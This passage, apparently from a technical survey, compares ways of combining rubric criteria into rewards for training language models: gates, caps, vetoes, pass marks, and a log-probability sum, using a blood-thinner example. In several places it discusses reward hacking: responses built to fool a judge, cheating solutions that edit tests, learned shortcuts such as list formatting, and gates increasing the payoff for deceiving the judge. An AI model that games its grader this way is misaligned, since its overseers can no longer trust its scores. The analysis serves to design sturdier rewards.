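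A veto can also penalize a mistake in the reply. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics that list common mistakes as "pitfalls". A confirmed pitfall removes all credit for the other criteria and for the final answer. A reply that misses an essential criterion loses only that criterion's weight, even though the instructions for writing the rubrics call such a reply "functionally useless". Adding rubric credit to a reward for correct final answers raised the model's average on a set of general and academic benchmarks from 66.25 to 67.74, or to 68.04 when the credit went to specific passages. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the veto.

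### The same replies under different rules

Suppose the rubric for the patient on a blood thinner has five equally weighted parts: stop the ibuprofen, call a doctor the same day, explain the bleeding risk, suggest a safer painkiller, and rest the knee. The table scores a reply that covers everything except the advice to stop the ibuprofen. That advice is the only essential part in every row except the second, where the call to the doctor is essential too.

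| Reply | Flat average | Gate, then average | Softened gate | Cap of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the essential part, meets four optional parts | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Meets one of two essential parts and three optional parts | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Meets the essential part and two of four optional parts | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Meets only the essential part | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

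The veto in *V-Rubrics* would leave the first reply's rubric credit at 0.80, unless the reply also made a listed mistake, such as calling ibuprofen safe. Taking the minimum over the five parts, as MetaRubric does with its three scores for a criterion, would give zero in every row because it treats all the parts as essential.

Under the softened gate, marking the call to the doctor as essential raises the first reply's score from 0 to 0.50, even though it should make the rubric stricter. The original gate gives zero both to a reply that only advises stopping the ibuprofen and to one that includes everything except that advice, although the former is clearly better for this patient. The cap avoids both problems but doesn't change the scores of weak replies. For example, a reply that omits the advice to stop and two other parts scores 0.40 with or without the cap.

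### When a pass mark protects an essential part

A plain weighted sum can protect an essential part if the score is used only to decide between pass and fail. Let the weights add up to 1, the essential part have weight *w*, and the pass mark be *T*. A reply that lacks the essential part can earn at most 1 − *w*, the total weight of all the other parts. It is certain to fail only if

1 − *w* < *T*, which is the same as *w* > 1 − *T*.

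Liu and colleagues report results with pass marks of 75 and 90 out of 100. In the example above, the other four parts total 0.80, so a response that meets all of them but omits the advice to stop would fail with a pass mark of 0.90 and pass with one of 0.75. For that omission to guarantee a fail at 0.75, the advice would need more than a quarter of the total weight.

Every essential part must meet this condition, so a rubric can protect at most three parts with a pass mark of 0.75 and at most nine with 0.90. Partial credit within a part weakens the protection, because a reply that half meets an essential part loses only *w*/2. For such a reply to fail, *w* must be more than twice 1 − *T*.

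Long rubrics can rarely satisfy the condition. A final package in DeliverBench is graded on about 150 criteria on average, with weights of at most 10. One criterion with the maximum weight would make up only about 6% of the total even if all the others were worth a single point. The Pentagon's CMMC scheme has the same problem, because a company can lose 22 points and still pass, but no requirement is worth more than five. It therefore needs separate rules about which gaps can stay open. The condition also doesn't help when a developer uses the weighted sum as a training reward, because the model still gets a reward of 0.80 for the reply that omits the instruction to stop.

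### A smooth form of "all must be good"

With a gate, a single verdict can move a score from 0 to 1. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a gradual alternative for reward models, which learn to score answers from pairs that people have compared. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is *σ*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where *r* is an answer's reward and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). They call an answer good on some quality if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. With a reward model for each quality *i*, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, the combined reward is

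*u* = Σ log *σ*(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ref</sup>).

The logarithm comes from the goal of the training:

1. The developer wants a model that gives the answers it would have given anyway, but only the good ones. Each answer's new probability should then be proportional to its old probability times its chance of being good.
2. Training usually maximizes a reward *u* minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of standard strength, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e<sup>*u*</sup>.
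3. The two match if *u* is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgments on different qualities are independent for a given answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all of them.

In Wang and colleagues' example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both answers, but the transformed reward favors the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45.

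Unlike an all-or-nothing reward, the sum rewards an improvement in one part even when the others are likely to fail. Doubling a part's chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.69 to the sum, regardless of the other parts. But the formula treats every quality as essential, and a developer can adjust only the reference answers. An easier reference makes the reward for that quality level off sooner.

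The experiments used a small version of PaLM 2, a long-outdated Google model. A larger reward model that wasn't used in training scored the answers. By its scores, the transformed sum produced more answers that beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness than the best weighted sum of raw rewards did. When the researchers applied the transformation to each quality separately, it also reduced the shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. These results show that the idea worked in 2024 on two broad qualities, but they provide little evidence about rubrics with many specific parts.

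*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a broader probabilistic framework. Under other assumptions, *σ* would no longer give the right probability, but a developer could still add the logarithms of the probabilities the model supplies. The same sum would work with a rubric judge that reports probabilities, though a confident mistake would lower it sharply. If the judge wrongly gives one part a 0.1% chance of being met, the sum falls by 6.9, as much as it would from about 65 parts at 90% each.

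### Three-level credit with hard limits

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* combines graded credit with two gates in a method called RLR3, which trains models to answer questions about images. If a criterion needs interpretation, the judge gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. If the criterion has a checkable answer, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The reward is

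content gate × format gate × weighted sum of the criteria.

The content gate allows one essential criterion to be partly met, but not two. The format gate gives zero to a response that gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages, however good its content. A response that exceeds the length limit also gets zero.

Before applying the content gate, RLR3 stretches the scores for each criterion to separate similar responses in a group. With a threshold of 0.5, the three-level scores stay the same, but scores from a program can change. A score of 0.6 would count as partly met on its own. If the scores in its group run from 0.4 to 0.9, it becomes 0.4, which closes the gate if the criterion is essential. Whether a response passes can therefore depend on the other responses in its group.

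On 15 image benchmarks, models trained with RLR3 averaged 77.7 to 78.2, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. RLR3 changes the criteria, the checks and the combination rule together, so it is unknown how much of this gain comes from the gates.

### Deciding which parts are essential

Someone has to choose which parts are essential, and a mistake in that choice can distort the score more than a slightly wrong weight. If a doctor carelessly marked "rest the knee" as essential, a gate would give zero to a reply that handled the dangerous drug combination perfectly but left out that advice.

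Reviewers can catch some of these mistakes. The evaluator for *Mind2Web 2* agreed with all 15 sampled rubrics but suggested changing how strictly two of them gave partial credit. A senior engineer checked every task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, including its grader. In RLR3 and *V-Rubrics*, language models write the rubrics and label the criteria, so a model that mislabels which criteria are essential could repeat the mistake across thousands of questions.

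The test for partial credit can help graders choose between a gate and a cap. A gate is appropriate only if the rest of the reply is worth almost nothing without the required part. If the rest has some value, that value is a sensible cap. For example, a reply that tells the patient to see her doctor today but never tells her to stop the ibuprofen might deserve 0.3, which is possible with a cap but not with a gate.

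### Judging errors at a gate

A wrong verdict also matters more at a gate. In the five-part example, suppose the reply meets all the optional parts and the judge scores them correctly. On the essential part, the judge rejects 7% of replies that contain the advice and credits 10% of those that don't. The table shows how these errors change the expected score.

| | Flat average | Cap of 0.60 | Gate |
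|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to a complete reply from false rejections | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Gain if false credit rises from 10% to 40% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Gain from adding the missing advice | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The loss in the first row is an average of very uneven losses. Under the gate, 93% of complete replies lose nothing and 7% lose everything. Even a very accurate judge can often get at least one check wrong when there are many. The rubrics in *Mind2Web 2* average 34 yes-or-no checks per task. If errors were independent, the judge's measured error rate of about 1% would produce at least one wrong verdict in 28% of tasks with 34 checks, though many of those wrong verdicts would affect only one branch of the tree.

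The gate makes the reward for deceiving the judge five times as large as it is under the flat average, which supports the worry that gates attract exploitation. It also increases the reward for adding the missing advice fivefold, so it doesn't favor deception over real improvement. A model in training will tend to learn whichever is easier, so the judge's accuracy at the gate is especially important.

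### Making gates more reliable

A program can check some gates without a judge's interpretation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* tested this on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses. Removing the program's check raised the rate of false credit from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses that never stated a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses designed to fool the judge. Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed at about 95%. The false-credit rates cover all criteria, not just essential ones. A language model still has to extract the value that the program checks, and the deceptive responses often earned false credit even with the check in place.

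Code is easier to check. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, programs score criteria that carry more than 99% of the total weight. Before release, Vrdoljak and colleagues required every grader to give full marks to a reference solution and zero to unchanged code. They also tried cheating solutions for 30 tasks, such as ones that edited the tests, and valid alternatives that the grader had to accept for 35 tasks. These trials can reveal both false credit and false rejections, but only in solutions that somebody thought to write. No comparable program can reliably check whether medical advice includes an instruction to stop taking ibuprofen.

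Training the judge is another option. For RLR3, the researchers had several leading models score the same responses and trained a smaller judge on the median scores. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, measured against the leading models' verdicts rather than people's. To guard against technical failures, *V-Rubrics* doesn't apply the veto if the call to the judge still fails after several retries.

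Several judges could also vote at the gate. RLR3 uses several models only to prepare its judge's training data, and *Mind2Web 2*, Gandhi and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues each score with a single judge model, so none of them tests voting. The likely benefit depends on the voting rule. The table assumes three judges that make mistakes independently at the error rates above.

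| The gate opens if | False rejections | False credit |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, working alone, accepts | 7% | 10% |
| At least two of three accept | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| All three accept | 20% | 0.1% |
| Any of the three accepts | 0.03% | 27% |

A majority vote again reduces both kinds of error. Requiring all three judges to accept makes sense only where false credit does far more harm than a false rejection, as it may for a dangerous instruction. A model trained under any of these rules would still tend to learn whatever mistakes the judges share.
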